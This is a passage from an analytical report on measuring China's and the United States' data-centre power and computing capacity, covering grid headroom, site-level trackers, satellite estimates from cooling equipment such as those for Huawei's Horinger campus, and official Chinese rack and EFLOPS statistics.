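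They took hourly demand from 2016 to 2024 in those areas, which cover 95% of the country's peak load. For each area they found the highest summer and winter demand in the nine years and treated it as the most that the system could serve in that season. They then added a constant new load to every hour and cut it whenever the total went over the limit:

cut in an hour = existing demand + new load − seasonal peak (or zero, if that is negative)

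curtailment rate = all cuts in a year / (new load × 8,760 hours)

Suppose a grid with a summer peak of 100 GW connects 10 GW of data centres. The data centres can run at full power when other customers use 90 GW or less, but have to cut their use by 4 GW when other customers use 94 GW. Norris and colleagues raised the new load until the average curtailment rate reached a chosen limit.

| Curtailment limit | New load (GW) | Hours a year with some cut | Average length of a cut (hours) |
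|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25% | 76 | 85 | 1.7 |
| 0.5% | 98 | 177 | 2.1 |
| 1% | 126 | 366 | 2.5 |
| 5% | 215 | 1,848 | 4.5 |

A limit of 0.25% allows cuts equal in energy to less than a day offline a year. These cuts are spread over 85 hours, during which the new load gives up about a quarter of its power on average. In 88% of those hours, at least half of the load can keep running. A cut in grid power need not stop any computing, because operators can switch to on-site batteries or generators, or move work elsewhere.

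At the 0.5% limit, PJM, which runs the grid in the mid-Atlantic states including Virginia, has the most headroom (18 GW), followed by MISO in the central states (15 GW). Texas and the plains grid to its north could each take about 10 GW. Areas with flatter demand have less headroom because their plants are idle for fewer hours.

Norris and colleagues did not model power lines or how quickly plants can change their output, and they write that their results are not an accurate estimate of the load the system could add. A data centre could stay under the regional peak and still overload its local substation. Using past demand as a stand-in for supply probably understates what the system can serve in summer and winter, since grids keep a reserve above their highest recorded demand. But it could overstate what the system can serve in April, May, September and October, because the calculation applies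 the summer limit to those months and grid operators usually take plants out for maintenance in spring and autumn. Where solar and wind supply a lot of the power, the riskiest hour may no longer be the one with the highest demand.

Critics outside Duke have focused on cost and practicality. Evolved Energy Research's *What Data Center Flexibility Really Costs* models California's grid and finds diminishing returns. The first flexible data centres can cover a few sharp peaks with their existing diesel generators. As more arrive, the cuts get longer and operators need equipment that costs more to buy or run. The consultancy treats flexibility as a temporary measure while utilities build lines and plants. Latitude Media points to cloud customers who require constant availability, and to the difficulty of making a data centre disconnect when its turn comes.

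Duke's Nicholas Institute published a follow-up in February 2026, summarised in its *Key Takeaways*. Ross and Ewing added the economics of running plants and keeping reserves, and looked five to ten years ahead. They estimate that flexible data centres would make 10 to 50% of new gas-fired capacity unnecessary, but they do not update the earlier figure of 76 to 126 GW. Latitude Media reports a saving of up to about 12 GW in the mildest scenario, where data centres leave the grid for the most expensive 1 or 2% of hours. This is a more cautious claim than "the grid has 100 GW to spare", and a better guide to policy. Shortly before the follow-up, PJM's board approved a scheme in which data centres either bring their own generation or accept early cuts to their power supply in return for a faster connection.

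The 26 GW of room implied by Goldman's margin is compatible with Duke's 98 GW, because the Duke figure is for a load that is partly cut at peak demand. The 98 GW is not comparable with Goldman's figure for China, which is for steady load. China's figure would also rise if its data centres accepted cuts, by an amount that depends on hourly demand in each province.

### Where the surplus is, and at what hour

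A national total combines regional surpluses and shortfalls that may be thousands of kilometres apart. If one region has 30 GW to spare and another is 10 GW short, the total is 20 GW. If no transmission line connects them, the first region can still host 30 GW of new demand and the second can host none.

Headroom varies widely across the United States. Goldman expects only marginal tightening in Texas and Georgia, where developers plan a lot of new generation, but higher reliability risks in the mid-Atlantic, the middle of the country and the Northwest. Power supply in Tennessee, New England and Florida is already so tight that these areas will probably have to limit data centre growth. Some American utilities report waits of seven to ten years for a large connection, according to Norris and colleagues. Yew and Wen cite an IEA estimate that a transmission line in an advanced economy takes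 four to eight years to build.

The queues exaggerate demand. Developers often apply in several regions and proceed only with the best site, so one data centre can appear in several forecasts. Koomey (2026), in *Separating fact from fiction in data center electricity forecasts*, warns regulators that such duplicates may inflate projected loads. Goldman assumes that only 60% of the capacity scheduled for the next year will open on time. Part of the American shortage therefore comes from projects that nobody will build, although other developers still have to wait behind them.

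China's limits are also local. The China Electricity Council, a power industry association, expects supply and demand to balance overall in 2026 but to be tight in some regions in summer, according to Webull's *China Telecommunication Union*, whose title mistranslates the council's name. *China's AI Boom Is Rewiring Its Power Grid*, a 2026 cover story by Zhao, Fan and Han in the business magazine Caixin, describes several places under strain. In Datong, a coal city west of Beijing, computing used over 6 TWh in 2025, about 40% more than the year before, and now accounts for 26.2% of the local grid's load. Data centres use nearly 30% of the electricity in Zhangjiakou. In the Gui'an district of Guizhou, the power authorities had to build a 500-kilovolt substation to double the area's grid capacity.

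Developers can finish a large computing centre in 8 to 24 months, but a substation takes three to five years. Grid companies also can't tell how much power a new centre will draw. Some centres reach 80% utilisation immediately, while others stay at 10 to 20% for years. A planner who builds for the full requested load may therefore leave an expensive substation underused, but building for less risks a power shortage. Electricity use at China's eight designated computing hubs has grown by 39.5% a year over the last three years, according to *China's Data Center Power Demand Could Quadruple by 2030 as AI Boom Accelerates*, while national consumption grew at around 5 to 7%.

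Spare capacity depends as much on the time of day as on the place. China's wind and solar farms are mostly in the north and west, where grid operators regularly curtail them, turning away electricity the grid cannot use. A region that curtails 1 GW of solar power for five hours around noon has 5 GWh a day to spare. That would run a data centre drawing about 0.2 GW around the clock, if someone paid for the batteries to store it. The same region may have no spare capacity at eight in the evening. CKGSB, a Beijing business school, notes that coal remains indispensable to China at periods of peak demand. Data centres that answer user queries make the timing problem worse, because their demand peaks during the day, along with that of offices and shops.

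### Whether China can use its surplus

After a tour of Chinese AI companies in 2025, Rui Ma wrote that people there treated energy as a "solved problem", a remark that Fortune (2025) helped spread. Much of the national evidence supports her. In *Powering China's data centres*, a July 2025 commentary from the energy consultancy Wood Mackenzie, Flowers and Thompson judged that China had not so far faced American-style constraints. A Chinese transformer took 48 weeks to arrive, compared with an average of 143 weeks in the United States, and an onshore wind farm took two years to develop instead of five.

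Gao Xing, an analyst at China Securities, told Zhao and colleagues that fears of widespread shortages are overblown because AI would add only 50 to 100 TWh a year to a system of over 10,000 TWh. The official projection of 800 TWh in 2030 implies a larger increase of about 126 TWh a year, but that is still around a quarter of the increase in national consumption in 2025.

China's construction plans could plausibly cover the growth in demand. A third of the 1,500 GW planned by 2030 is not renewable, and at the 85% assumed above, those 500 GW would supply about 425 GW of firm capacity. If total demand, including computing, grows by 5% a year, average demand will rise by about 327 GW, which requires 376 GW with a reserve. The peak will rise by more than that, but wind, hydro and batteries will help cover the difference. On these numbers, China would build enough capacity for its data centres,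 but its surplus would not keep growing as Goldman describes.

The doubts are about moving computing work to where the power is. Damien Ma (2026), in *Are Data Centers the Solution to China's Renewables Excess Capacity?*, observes that the largest computing clusters are in Inner Mongolia and Ningxia, among the regions that curtail the most wind and solar. Ma, who directs the think tank Carnegie China, reads the government's latest energy plan as an attempt to use computing to absorb that surplus. In *China's AI boom to drive data centre power demand to 774 TWh by 2030*, Wood Mackenzie expects "compute follows power" to work for training, batch processing and storage, which can tolerate delay, but expects queries and financial services to stay near eastern cities. Even for work that could move, operators and customers worry about data security and service guarantees, and the initial investment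 is large.

Distance also reduces the savings from cheap western electricity, which disappear if bandwidth costs more than the power saves. An executive told Zhao and colleagues that sending a large training dataset from east to west over the network could take months, so companies sometimes transport hard drives instead. Power could be sent east instead, but Yuan found in *How China is managing the rising energy demand from data centres* (2025) that trading renewable electricity between provinces remains difficult because output varies and long-distance transmission is expensive.

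The optimists are probably right that generation will not limit China's data centres nationally before 2030. The surplus is most usable for training in the north and west, on sites where a substation already exists or is under construction. It is much less usable for answering queries in Shanghai or Guangdong. Forecasts of data centre demand are also changing quickly. Wood Mackenzie's figure for Chinese consumption in 2030 rose from 479 TWh in July 2025 to 774 TWh about a year later, an increase of 34 GW in average draw.

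Spare electricity becomes computing capacity only if someone builds data centres and fills them with chips. Goldman Sachs put China's data centre capacity at about 30 GW in 2025, and Rystad Energy expects a little over 60 GW in 2030. The extra 30 GW would use less than a quarter of the 139 GW of spare capacity that remains after a reserve, based on Goldman's figures. Money is scarcer than power. Damien Ma cites a Goldman estimate that the top American cloud companies outspent the four largest Chinese firms on AI infrastructure by about eight to one. He suggests that part of the difference may be data centres that the Chinese state paid for, which company accounts would not show.

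## Counting data centres site by site

To find out how much capacity a country has already built, analysts list its data centres, give each a size and an opening date, and add up the sizes. Market trackers sell such lists to investors and suppliers. SemiAnalysis, a chip and data centre research firm, left China out of its list until Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi (2026) published a first total of over 24 GW in *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom*. They also found the fifteenfold spread in published estimates.

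### From documents to a total

A tracker starts from records that owners must file or choose to publish, such as company accounts, planning permits, utility documents, leases and press releases. Its staff then work out which records describe the same place. Commercial trackers rarely explain this step in detail, but some academics do. Xie, Bistline and colleagues (2026), in *AI climate trajectories shaped by growth, power choices and decarbonization*, collected 14,939 web pages from operators, governments, utilities and other sources. They linked the records by operator and location, merged buildings on the same campus, and counted 9,946 data centres worldwide.

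Each site then needs a power figure. Xie and colleagues use the reported IT power if there is one, then a validated figure for the whole site. If they have neither, they reconstruct the power from what they know about the building:

IT power (MW) = racks × typical kW per rack / 1,000

IT power (MW) = server floor (m²) × 10.76 × watts per square foot / 1,000,000

IT power (MW) = AI chips × kW per chip / 1,000

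These formulas can give different answers for the same site. A data centre with 5,000 racks on 20,000 square metres of server floor has an estimated 40 MW of IT power at 8 kW per rack, but 32 MW at 150 watts per square foot. Xie and colleagues apply the methods in a fixed order so that an analyst can't pick the largest answer each time, which would substantially inflate the total over thousands of sites.

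The last input is time. Xie and colleagues multiply each project's power by a realisation factor, which is the share of planned capacity that projects at that stage are expected to deliver, and then by a ramp that rises to 100% over several years. With a realisation factor of 60% and a three-year ramp, a 200 MW project counts as 40 MW in its first year and 120 MW in its third. SemiAnalysis instead gives each building its own quarterly delivery schedule through 2032.

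### Duplicates, gaps and mixed stages

Double counting is easy because a landlord, its tenant and a local government may all announce the same building. Rystad Energy writes that companies including 21Vianet (now VNET, a data centre landlord), Huawei and ByteDance have secured around 10 GW of projects in the Ulanqab region of Inner Mongolia. According to Epoch AI's *VNET Bayin Ulanqab* (2026), VNET has its own 10 GW project, which includes a campus at Ulanqab, and the chips there possibly belong to ByteDance. A careless tracker could list one campus under three names. Doing so for the whole 10 GW would produce an error nearly as large as SemiAnalysis's total for China.

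Campuses cause a similar problem. The *Huawei* entry in Baxtel, a commercial directory of data centres, lists the neighbours of a Huawei site at Horinger, a new district near Hohhot, the capital of Inner Mongolia. It shows nine numbered China Telecom sites within two miles, and a separate entry for China Telecom's "Inner Mongolia Information Park". If the park's power already includes that of the nine sites, adding up all ten entries counts their power twice.

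Missing sites, by contrast, make the total too low. A tracker that works mainly from the accounts of listed companies will undercount capacity in China, where the largest tenant, ByteDance, is private. Everlyn and colleagues estimate that ByteDance occupies about a fifth of delivered capacity, nearly all of it rented. The two Chinese landlords listed in the United States, GDS and VNET, have won barely a third of ByteDance's and Alibaba's orders since 2024, so their accounts contain little about the rest. State-owned telecom carriers own a third of national capacity.

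The total also depends on which stages of project an analyst counts. VNET's Ulanqab campus has 221 MW of IT power today, and Epoch AI projects 700 MW by the third quarter of 2027. The wider project is planned to reach 10 GW, about 45 times today's figure. DC Byte's *2026 Global Data Centre Index Report* (2026) lists project stages separately. In Finland, 84% of the capacity it tracks is at an early stage, so including early-stage projects makes the Finnish total about six times as large.

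Some sites are fully built but only partly operating. Tom's Hardware relays a Bloomberg report, based on one unnamed person, that the Chinese AI developer Z.ai has finished building a 1 GW data centre and has switched on part of it. Someone counting capacity could reasonably record 1 GW, an estimate of the fraction in use, or nothing until better evidence appears.

Opening dates are no more reliable than sizes. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* compares the developer Khazna's announcements with images of its 100 MW site at Ajman in the United Arab Emirates. In October 2024 Khazna promised to have the site running by the third quarter of 2025. In April 2025 it announced that the steel structures were complete, but an image from eighteen days earlier shows unfinished foundations. By then Khazna had postponed completion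 of the first phase to December 2026. A tracker that used the October 2024 date would have counted the site more than a year too early.

Site lists can also undercount capacity in China. Builders there routinely finish a 100 MW data centre in under twelve months, according to Everlyn and colleagues, so a list a year out of date can miss whole campuses.

### SemiAnalysis, Rystad and the rental market

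SemiAnalysis's figure of 24 GW of operating capacity covers more than 1,000 facilities and over 60 operators. Everlyn and colleagues leave out about 20 GW of planned capacity with delivery dates and another 30 GW that developers have only announced. The three figures total about 74 GW, three times the operating capacity.

Rystad Energy puts China's installed capacity at 32 GW at the end of 2025 and expects 40 GW by the end of 2026. Adding announced projects brings its estimate for 2030 to just over 60 GW. Its 2025 figure is a third higher than SemiAnalysis's total, and its 2026 figure is two thirds higher.

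One possible reason is that the two firms measure different kinds of power. Data centre landlords usually quote IT power, and SemiAnalysis counts many rented buildings. If its 24 GW is IT power, it equals 35 GW of facility power at the IEA's average PUE for China (1.47), which falls between Rystad's two figures. The pipelines would then agree as well. Rystad notes that new large data centres in China must have a PUE of 1.25 or lower, and at 1.25 SemiAnalysis's 20 GW of dated pipeline equals 25 GW of facility power, which brings the total to 60 GW. The match could be a coincidence, since some of SemiAnalysis's pipeline may arrive after 2030.

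Another possible reason is that the two firms count different kinds of site. SemiAnalysis's sites average up to 24 MW each, which suggests that it concentrates on purpose-built data centres. Rystad may include more of the small server rooms that banks, ministries and ordinary businesses run for themselves. To check this, an outsider would have to compare the two lists building by building, but both firms sell their detailed data instead of publishing it.

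Many property market reports cover only colocation sites, because their readers want to know about rents, competitors and vacancy. Such a report would include nearly all of ByteDance's capacity, roughly 5 GW on SemiAnalysis's figures, but not a campus that Huawei built for its own chips. A report may also cover only the main cities. Beijing has 2.4 GW of live capacity according to DC Byte, about a tenth of SemiAnalysis's national total, so a colocation report on a handful of cities could easily give a single-digit number of gigawatts, which would be a poor estimate of China's total capacity.

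All these totals count only data centres inside China. Everlyn and colleagues expect Chinese cloud companies to be leasing nearly 4 GW abroad by 2029, which would count as Chinese compute if capacity is assigned by who uses it, but not if it is assigned by where it is located.

### How much of the fifteenfold spread is definitional

The table below shows how much the estimates can vary with definitions alone. All the calculations start from SemiAnalysis's figures, assume the 24 GW is facility power, and differ only in what they count. They use the IEA's PUE for China and world-average load factor of 48%, and Rystad's estimate that AI and high-performance computing make up 39% of Chinese capacity in 2026.

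| What the analyst counts | Calculation | GW |
|---|---|---|
| Operating, dated and announced | 24 + 20 + 30 | 74 |
| Operating and dated | 24 + 20 | 44 |
| Operating | 24 | 24 |
| IT power of operating sites | 24 / 1.47 | 16.3 |
| Average draw of operating sites | 24 × 0.48 | 11.5 |
| Operating AI sites | 24 × 0.39 | 9.4 |
| IT power of operating AI sites | 24 × 0.39 / 1.47 | 6.4 |
| Average IT draw of operating AI sites | 24 × 0.39 / 1.47 × 0.48 | 3.1 |

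The figure in the top row is 24 times the one in the bottom row. Few analysts would publish the bottom figure as "China's data centre capacity", but the others all resemble figures in circulation. Even without the bottom row, the largest figure is nearly twelve times the smallest.

The estimates still disagree when they share a definition. The next table gives five estimates for the whole country as installed facility power, again using a load factor of 48% to convert those originally stated as average draw or annual consumption.

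| Estimate | Published figure | Installed capacity (GW) |
|---|---|---|
| IDCA | 8.5 GW average draw | 18 |
| Everlyn and colleagues | 24 GW | 24, or 35 if IT power |
| Goldman Sachs | 30 GW | 30 |
| Rystad Energy | 32 GW | 32 |
| National Energy Administration | 170 TWh a year | 40 |

The highest estimate is 2.3 times the lowest. Using a different load factor would not close that gap, because both estimates are calculated from electricity use and would rise or fall together. The other three estimates lie between 24 and 35 GW, and growth during 2026 accounts for some of that difference.

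These five may not include the two extremes that Everlyn and colleagues had in mind, so the division is rough. But differences in definition probably explain most of the fifteenfold spread, leaving a factor of about two that reflects uncertainty about what exists.

### Estimating power from cooling equipment

Satellite images provide a check that does not depend on what owners disclose. Almost all the electricity that enters a data centre turns into heat, and the cooling equipment usually stands on the roof or beside the building. Epoch AI's *Methodology* describes how its researchers use this equipment to estimate a site's power.

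Researchers first have to find the site. News reports, permits and company statements usually give an approximate location, and the researchers then search images of the area for a large building with cooling units, a row of backup generators and an electrical substation. Warehouses and factories rarely have all three. In China the substation is often in its own building, which makes it harder to recognise.

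Next they identify the type of cooling unit, count the units, and measure the number and diameter of the fans. A statistical model fitted to the specifications of hundreds of cooling products converts these measurements into the heat each unit can remove. The site's IT power is then:

IT power = capacity per cooling unit × number of units / cooling overhead

The calculation includes a cooling overhead because the cooling units also remove heat from power supplies and lighting. Multiplying the estimated IT power by the site's peak PUE gives its facility power. If only a site's facility power is known, dividing it by about 1.3 gives a fair estimate of IT power. The 99 sites in Epoch AI's database have a combined 20.4 GW of facility power and 15.7 GW of IT power, a ratio of 1.3.

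The researchers counted seven cooling towers at a Google building in Omaha, each with two 5.5-metre fans, and the model used these to estimate a cooling capacity of 210.5 MW. A permit for the same building lists a water flow of 144,480 gallons a minute. By standard industry conversions, that flow corresponds to 212 MW of cooling, which is within 1% of the model's estimate.

Omaha is one of only two sites where Epoch AI obtained the true cooling capacity, and the model's estimates were almost exactly right at both. Where Epoch AI had another reference value, such as an estimate from a known number of chips, the model's estimates were between 77% and 118% of that value. This range probably makes the method look more accurate than it is, because the researchers adjusted the model after comparing it with the same reference data. Epoch AI expects 80% of its IT power estimates to be within a factor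 of 1.4 of the truth, so if it estimates 200 MW, the true figure is probably between roughly 140 and 280 MW. Product specifications suggest that actual cooling capacity could be as much as double or as little as half what the model predicts, though Epoch AI has not seen an error that large in practice.

Mistaking one type of cooling unit for another can cause a worse error. At Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin, the researchers first mistook air-cooled condensers for cooling towers and estimated 1.5 GW. They knew this was unrealistic for a building of that size, but they might not have noticed a smaller error.

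Combining several sources gives a better estimate than relying on one. For the Stargate data centre that OpenAI uses in Abilene, Texas, Epoch AI has six estimates of facility power, based on direct reports, chip numbers and cooling equipment. The estimates range from 139 to 190 MW per building, and Epoch AI settled on 147 MW. Few countries publish as many permits and utility documents as the United States, so estimates for other places often rest on the cooling model, with much less to check it against.

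To convert IT power into computing capacity, the researchers need to know which chips the data centre uses. If nobody has disclosed this, they infer it from what the owner was buying shortly before the building opened. They then use the chip's power draw to work out the number of chips, and its speed to convert that number into H100e.

### Huawei's campus at Horinger

*What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) applies this method to one of the largest AI data centres in China. Huawei's campus has three zones with nearly identical three-storey buildings. The buildings in the North zone have few cooling towers, so Cottier and Bye judged them unlikely to hold powerful AI chips and left them out of the estimate. Four completed buildings in the West and South zones have dense cooling equipment, and their modelled IT power is 286 MW.

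This figure is what the cooling could support if the buildings were full. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) multiplies it by 76%, the reported share of racks in use across the Horinger district, which gives about 216 MW. One of the four buildings had not yet shown signs of operation, so the current figure is 170 MW.

| Date | AI buildings operating | IT power (MW) | H100e |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2025 | 1 | 42 | 19,000 |
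| May 2026 | 2 | 87 | 41,000 |
| August 2026 | 3 | 170 | 81,000 |
| December 2026 (expected) | 4 | 216 | 104,000 |
| February 2028 (projected) | 5 | 351 | 141,000 |

Small details in satellite images can suggest that a building is operating. One image shows what looks like water vapour above a cooling tower. In others, some of the fans have coloured "ghosts", which appear when a fan moves while the satellite records different colours a moment apart. Cars outside and the absence of cranes are further evidence.

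Cottier and Bye assumed that Huawei installs its chips four months after their recorded sale. That gives about 105,000 Ascend 910C chips, Huawei's main AI chip at the time, and 8,000 of the older 910B. The 170 MW is equivalent to 1,500 watts per chip, including its share of the server and network. Each 910C counts as about 0.76 H100e, so the 910Cs account for nearly 80,000 of the 81,000 H100e.

They then compared their Horinger estimate with Huawei's total sales. Huawei had sold an estimated 907,000 910Cs by the end of March 2026, so Horinger would hold 11% of them, a plausible share for a flagship site. The check is weak, though, because half or double that share would also look possible. Their 90% confidence interval for the site runs from 36,000 to 141,000 H100e.

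The largest AI data centre in the world, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Memphis, had 946 MW of IT power and 1,112,000 H100e in August, according to Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* (2026). Horinger has 18% of its power but only 7% of its compute, because Colossus 2 uses newer Nvidia chips that do about two and a half times as much computation per watt. Horinger's confidence interval runs from 3% to 13% of Colossus 2's compute. The comparison also dates quickly, since a later Epoch AI figure of 1,475,000 H100e for Colossus 2 would reduce Horinger's share of compute to 5.5%.

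A wrong guess about a site's chips could distort an estimate of its compute more than an error in its power. Epoch AI's *Alibaba Zhangbei* (2026) describes a campus in Hebei with 169 MW of IT power, almost the same as Horinger. Epoch AI estimates its compute at only 32,000 H100e because it believes Alibaba filled the campus with H20s, slower chips that Nvidia designed to comply with American export rules. If the campus held the same mix of Ascend chips as Horinger, it would have about 80,000 H100e but look the same from above.

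### What satellites can and cannot show

Satellite images work best for a large site that one company built for AI. Land clearing, foundations, roofs and cooling units appear in sequence over months, and a developer can't easily hide a building several football fields long. The Federation of American Scientists considers them more useful for tracking construction than for monitoring a finished site, which changes little from outside.

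Smaller data centres are much harder to find. Many are in existing office blocks, factories or industrial parks, with no new land clearing and perhaps no separate substation. Water-cooled chillers are usually indoors. Even a large site can lack the usual signs. Epoch AI notes that a standard Amazon data centre has no obvious fans outside, yet can hold tens of thousands of Amazon's own AI chips. Epoch AI also warns that sites under 100 MW could add up to a significant share of the world's AI compute. In China, where the average site in SemiAnalysis's list is far below 100 MW, such sites could hold most of the country's AI compute.

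An image of the cooling on a rented data centre may give a good estimate of its total power, but it can't show how much of that power serves AI or how many tenants share the building. At Ulanqab, for instance, Epoch AI can only suggest that ByteDance may own the chips.

Satellite images also cannot show the chips themselves. In late 2024, the researchers Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz argued that satellites are of limited use for tracking computing power, because it is difficult to determine the number of chips, their type and their power consumption from images. The Federation of American Scientists agrees that the hardware is invisible but defends the method for verifying construction and making broad estimates of capacity. The evidence from Horinger supports both views. Images establish that Huawei put up the buildings and roughly how much heat they can remove, but any chip count relies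 on a district-wide occupancy rate and estimates of sales.

A turning fan shows that some heat is leaving the building. Analysts can't see how fast it is turning, so they can't tell a full hall from one that is a fifth full, or working chips from ones that are switched on but idle. Thermal images could help. In March 2026 the British company SatVu launched a satellite that measures heat at a resolution of up to 3.5 metres, fine enough to pick out individual buildings. Repeated measurements might show how hard a site's cooling is working, but they wouldn't show which chips produced the heat or what those chips were computing.

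### How much of China the public datasets include

Epoch AI estimates that its database covered 46% of the world's AI computing capacity on 3 December 2026, with a 90% confidence interval of 30 to 79%. Most of the sites are in the United States. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* listing reported 86 sites in September, three of them in China according to Globaia's *The Build-out*, which visualises the same data. Globaia attributes this distribution to what open sources can verify and warns against reading it as a map of where companies are building. Epoch AI has tried to correct the imbalance by accepting smaller sites abroad than in the United States.

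Coverage of China is probably far below the global figure. Three campuses in the database, at Horinger, Ulanqab and Zhangbei, have a combined 560 MW of IT power, or about 0.8 GW of facility power at a PUE of 1.4. Rystad's estimates imply that China will have around 15.6 GW of AI and high-performance computing capacity at the end of 2026, so the three campuses would be about 5% of the total. Including Huawei's site at Wuhu, which is also in the database, would raise the share a little. Cottier and Bye searched the main Chinese hubs and found only two sites, Ulanqab and Wuhu, that were likely to be as large as Horinger or slightly larger. If they are right, the missing capacity is mostly at smaller sites, which are the hardest to identify in satellite images.

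Lists based on documents do no better. Xie and colleagues confirmed a site as an AI data centre only if there was specific public evidence of AI hardware, workloads or infrastructure, and 181 of their 451 candidate records passed. They trained a model on the confirmed sites to look for similar ones, and treated records without such evidence as unresolved rather than assuming that those sites had no AI chips. For 2030 they find 35.3 GW of AI capacity in the United States but only 2.5 GW in China. Rystad's forecast implies 29 GW for China in the same year, although its category is broader. Epoch AI's projections for Horinger and Ulanqab in early 2028, plus Zhangbei's current capacity, total 1.2 GW of IT power, about half of what Xie and colleagues find in all of China for 2030. Their Chinese figure is best read as a minimum.

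Some information about Chinese sites exists but is not public. An older Epoch AI dataset of over 500 computing clusters covered an estimated 10 to 20% of world capacity in March 2025. It includes Chinese clusters without names or links and rounds their values to one significant figure, so a cluster of 14,000 chips would appear as 10,000. Epoch AI keeps the full records private "to protect the data sources". Outsiders therefore can't check an anonymous entry against a satellite image or a company announcement, or tell whether it duplicates a site in another list.

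## What China's official computing statistics count

Public site lists include only a small part of China's data centres, so analysts also use the Chinese government's national totals. The government publishes three series: standard racks, "intelligent computing" in EFLOPS, and utilisation. Most of the figures come from the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT). Its think tank, the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), explains some of the methods. The National Data Administration, a separate agency, also gives totals in its yearly report on "Digital China". The totals come without a list of facilities, so outsiders can't check them site by site.

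### What the ministry means by computing power

MIIT's *Action Plan for the High-Quality Development of Computing Power Infrastructure* (2023), which Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) translated, defines a country's computing power as a sum:

total = general + intelligent + supercomputing

General computing runs on ordinary processors (CPUs), and intelligent computing runs on graphics processors and other chips suited to AI. The plan equates 1 EFLOPS with 500,000 mainstream server CPUs, or 2 trillion calculations a second for each CPU, but its glossary doesn't specify the number format. The Beijing municipal government's *名词解释* ("Glossary") defines computing power in nearly the same words and specifies a 32-bit format.

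CAICT also worked in 32-bit terms when it made its own estimate for 2021. CAICT's *White Paper on China's Computing Power Development Index (2022)* (2022) gives the method:

intelligent computing = sum over six years of (AI servers shipped × average speed of that year's AI servers)

CAICT calculated that about 500,000 AI servers provided 104 EFLOPS. The same calculation for 19.6 million general servers gave 95 EFLOPS, and supercomputers added 3, for a total of 202. This was 44% higher than MIIT's figure of 140 for the same year. Both official totals are reasonable, but they measure different things. MIIT counted data centre infrastructure, whereas CAICT counted equipment sold in China, which would include servers in offices, in storage or already scrapped.

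CAICT also applied its method to the whole world and found that China had 45% of all intelligent computing in 2021 and the United States 28%. That ranking calls for caution because it depends on what counted as an AI server in the market data and on the average speed CAICT assigned to each year's machines.

### From racks to gigawatts

China had over 13.73 million standard racks at the end of 2025, according to the National Data Administration's report, which Global Times' *China ranks second globally in intelligent computing power* (2026) summarises. At 2.5 kW each, that is

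13.73 million × 2.5 kW = 34.3 GW

The 34 GW is the nominal power of the IT equipment alone. Huanqiu's *2025中国算力大会* (2025) ("2025 China Computing Power Conference") reports an official average PUE of 1.42 for mid-2025. Multiplying the IT power by this PUE gives 48.7 GW of facility power, about 50% more than Rystad Energy's 32 GW. The 34 GW is close to Rystad's total only because it leaves out the non-IT power that Rystad includes.

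Measured electricity use is far lower than nominal rack power. Computing centres drew an average of 19.4 GW in 2025, according to the National Energy Administration. At a PUE of 1.42, about 13.7 GW of that would have reached IT equipment, or 40% of the nominal rack power. Estimates for 2024 show a similar gap. Yuan cites figures from 100 TWh (the IEA) to about 200 TWh (Goldman Sachs), or 8 to 16 GW of IT power at the same PUE. Asia Business Daily's *China's Computing Power Grows Rapidly* reports over nine million racks at the end of that year, or over 22.5 GW of nominal power.

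Part of the gap arises because many of the racks opened late in 2025 and used little electricity that year. The average count over the year was about 11 million, or 28 GW. The larger reason is that racks count as "in use" if their data centre is open, even if the racks themselves are empty. CAICT put the number in use at the end of 2021 at over 5.2 million, but said operators had filled just over 55% of them.

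If operators had filled an average of 71% of the racks in 2025, the filled racks would have had a nominal power of 20 GW and drawn a little over two thirds of it. If they had filled 60%, the filled racks would have drawn about four fifths of their nominal power. Either share is plausible for servers with spare capacity, so the rack count and the electricity figure are compatible once empty racks are excluded.

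Official definitions of a "standard rack" differ. Shanghai Municipal Commission of Economy and Informatization's *关于做好2021年本市数据中心统筹建设有关事项的通知* (2021) ("Notice on coordinating the city's data centre construction in 2021"), a call for new projects, defines it as 6 kW of IT power, while the national definition is 2.5 kW. The 30,000 racks that Shanghai planned to approve would supply 180 MW on the city's definition and 75 MW on the national one. If a city reported 6 kW racks and nobody converted them, the national total would be too low.

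### What 71.4% utilisation means

Xinhua's *China's intelligent computing capacity reaches 2,185 EFLOPS* (2026) gives the overall utilisation of China's computing facilities as 71.4% at the end of June 2026, but doesn't define utilisation. The figure probably isn't the share of chips at work, so it may not mean that China's computers are very busy.

Beijing's glossary defines data centre utilisation as the number of racks in use divided by the total number of racks. The Chinese term, 上架率, means "on-rack rate", but CSET's translators render it as "availability rate", which hides the meaning. National targets use the same term, including the goal of at least 60% by the end of 2025 in the Chinese government's *数据中心绿色低碳发展专项行动计划* ("Special action plan for green and low-carbon data centres"). The 71.4% figure is consistent with the rate of 55% in 2021 and the 60% target, so it is most likely also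 the share of racks in use.

A filled rack contains servers, but they may be idle. CAICT's *人工智能算力基础设施赋能研究报告* (2025) ("Research report on AI computing infrastructure") switches between measures. It praises a centre in Lichuan, in Hubei province, for a "filling rate" above 80% within three months, and one in Ningbo for a "computing power usage rate" above 80%. Only the second rate appears to measure computing work. The report also finds that loads vary widely between AI centres and are a particular concern at those that local governments built.

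Local officials also have a reason to report high rates. Under the action plan, a city whose data centres have been open for over a year and are less than half full should not, in principle, plan new clusters or large data centres. MIIT's 2023 plan already called for closer scrutiny of new projects in areas with rates below 50%. This incentive is not evidence of false reporting, but reported rates are least reliable where the true rate is near 50%.

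### One machine, seven speeds

EFLOPS figures are harder to interpret than rack counts because a chip's speed depends on whether it is processing 64-, 32-, 16- or 8-bit numbers. Physics simulations often need the precision of 64 bits, while AI models can usually run with 16 or fewer.

LineShine, a supercomputer in Shenzhen, shows how much this matters. *Report On The Chinese LineShine System* (Dongarra, 2026) gives the machine's theoretical peak performance in four number formats and its results on three tests. Jack Dongarra, a computer scientist at the University of Tennessee, co-founded the TOP500 list of the fastest supercomputers.

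| Measure | Billion billion calculations per second |
|---|---|
| HPCG, a 64-bit test that depends heavily on memory | 0.022 |
| Linpack, the 64-bit test behind the TOP500 | 2.198 |
| Peak, 64-bit | 2.7 |
| Peak, 32-bit | 5.4 |
| HPL-MxP, a test that mixes 16-bit and longer numbers | 7.92 |
| Peak, 16-bit | 11 |
| Peak, 8-bit integers | 40.2 |

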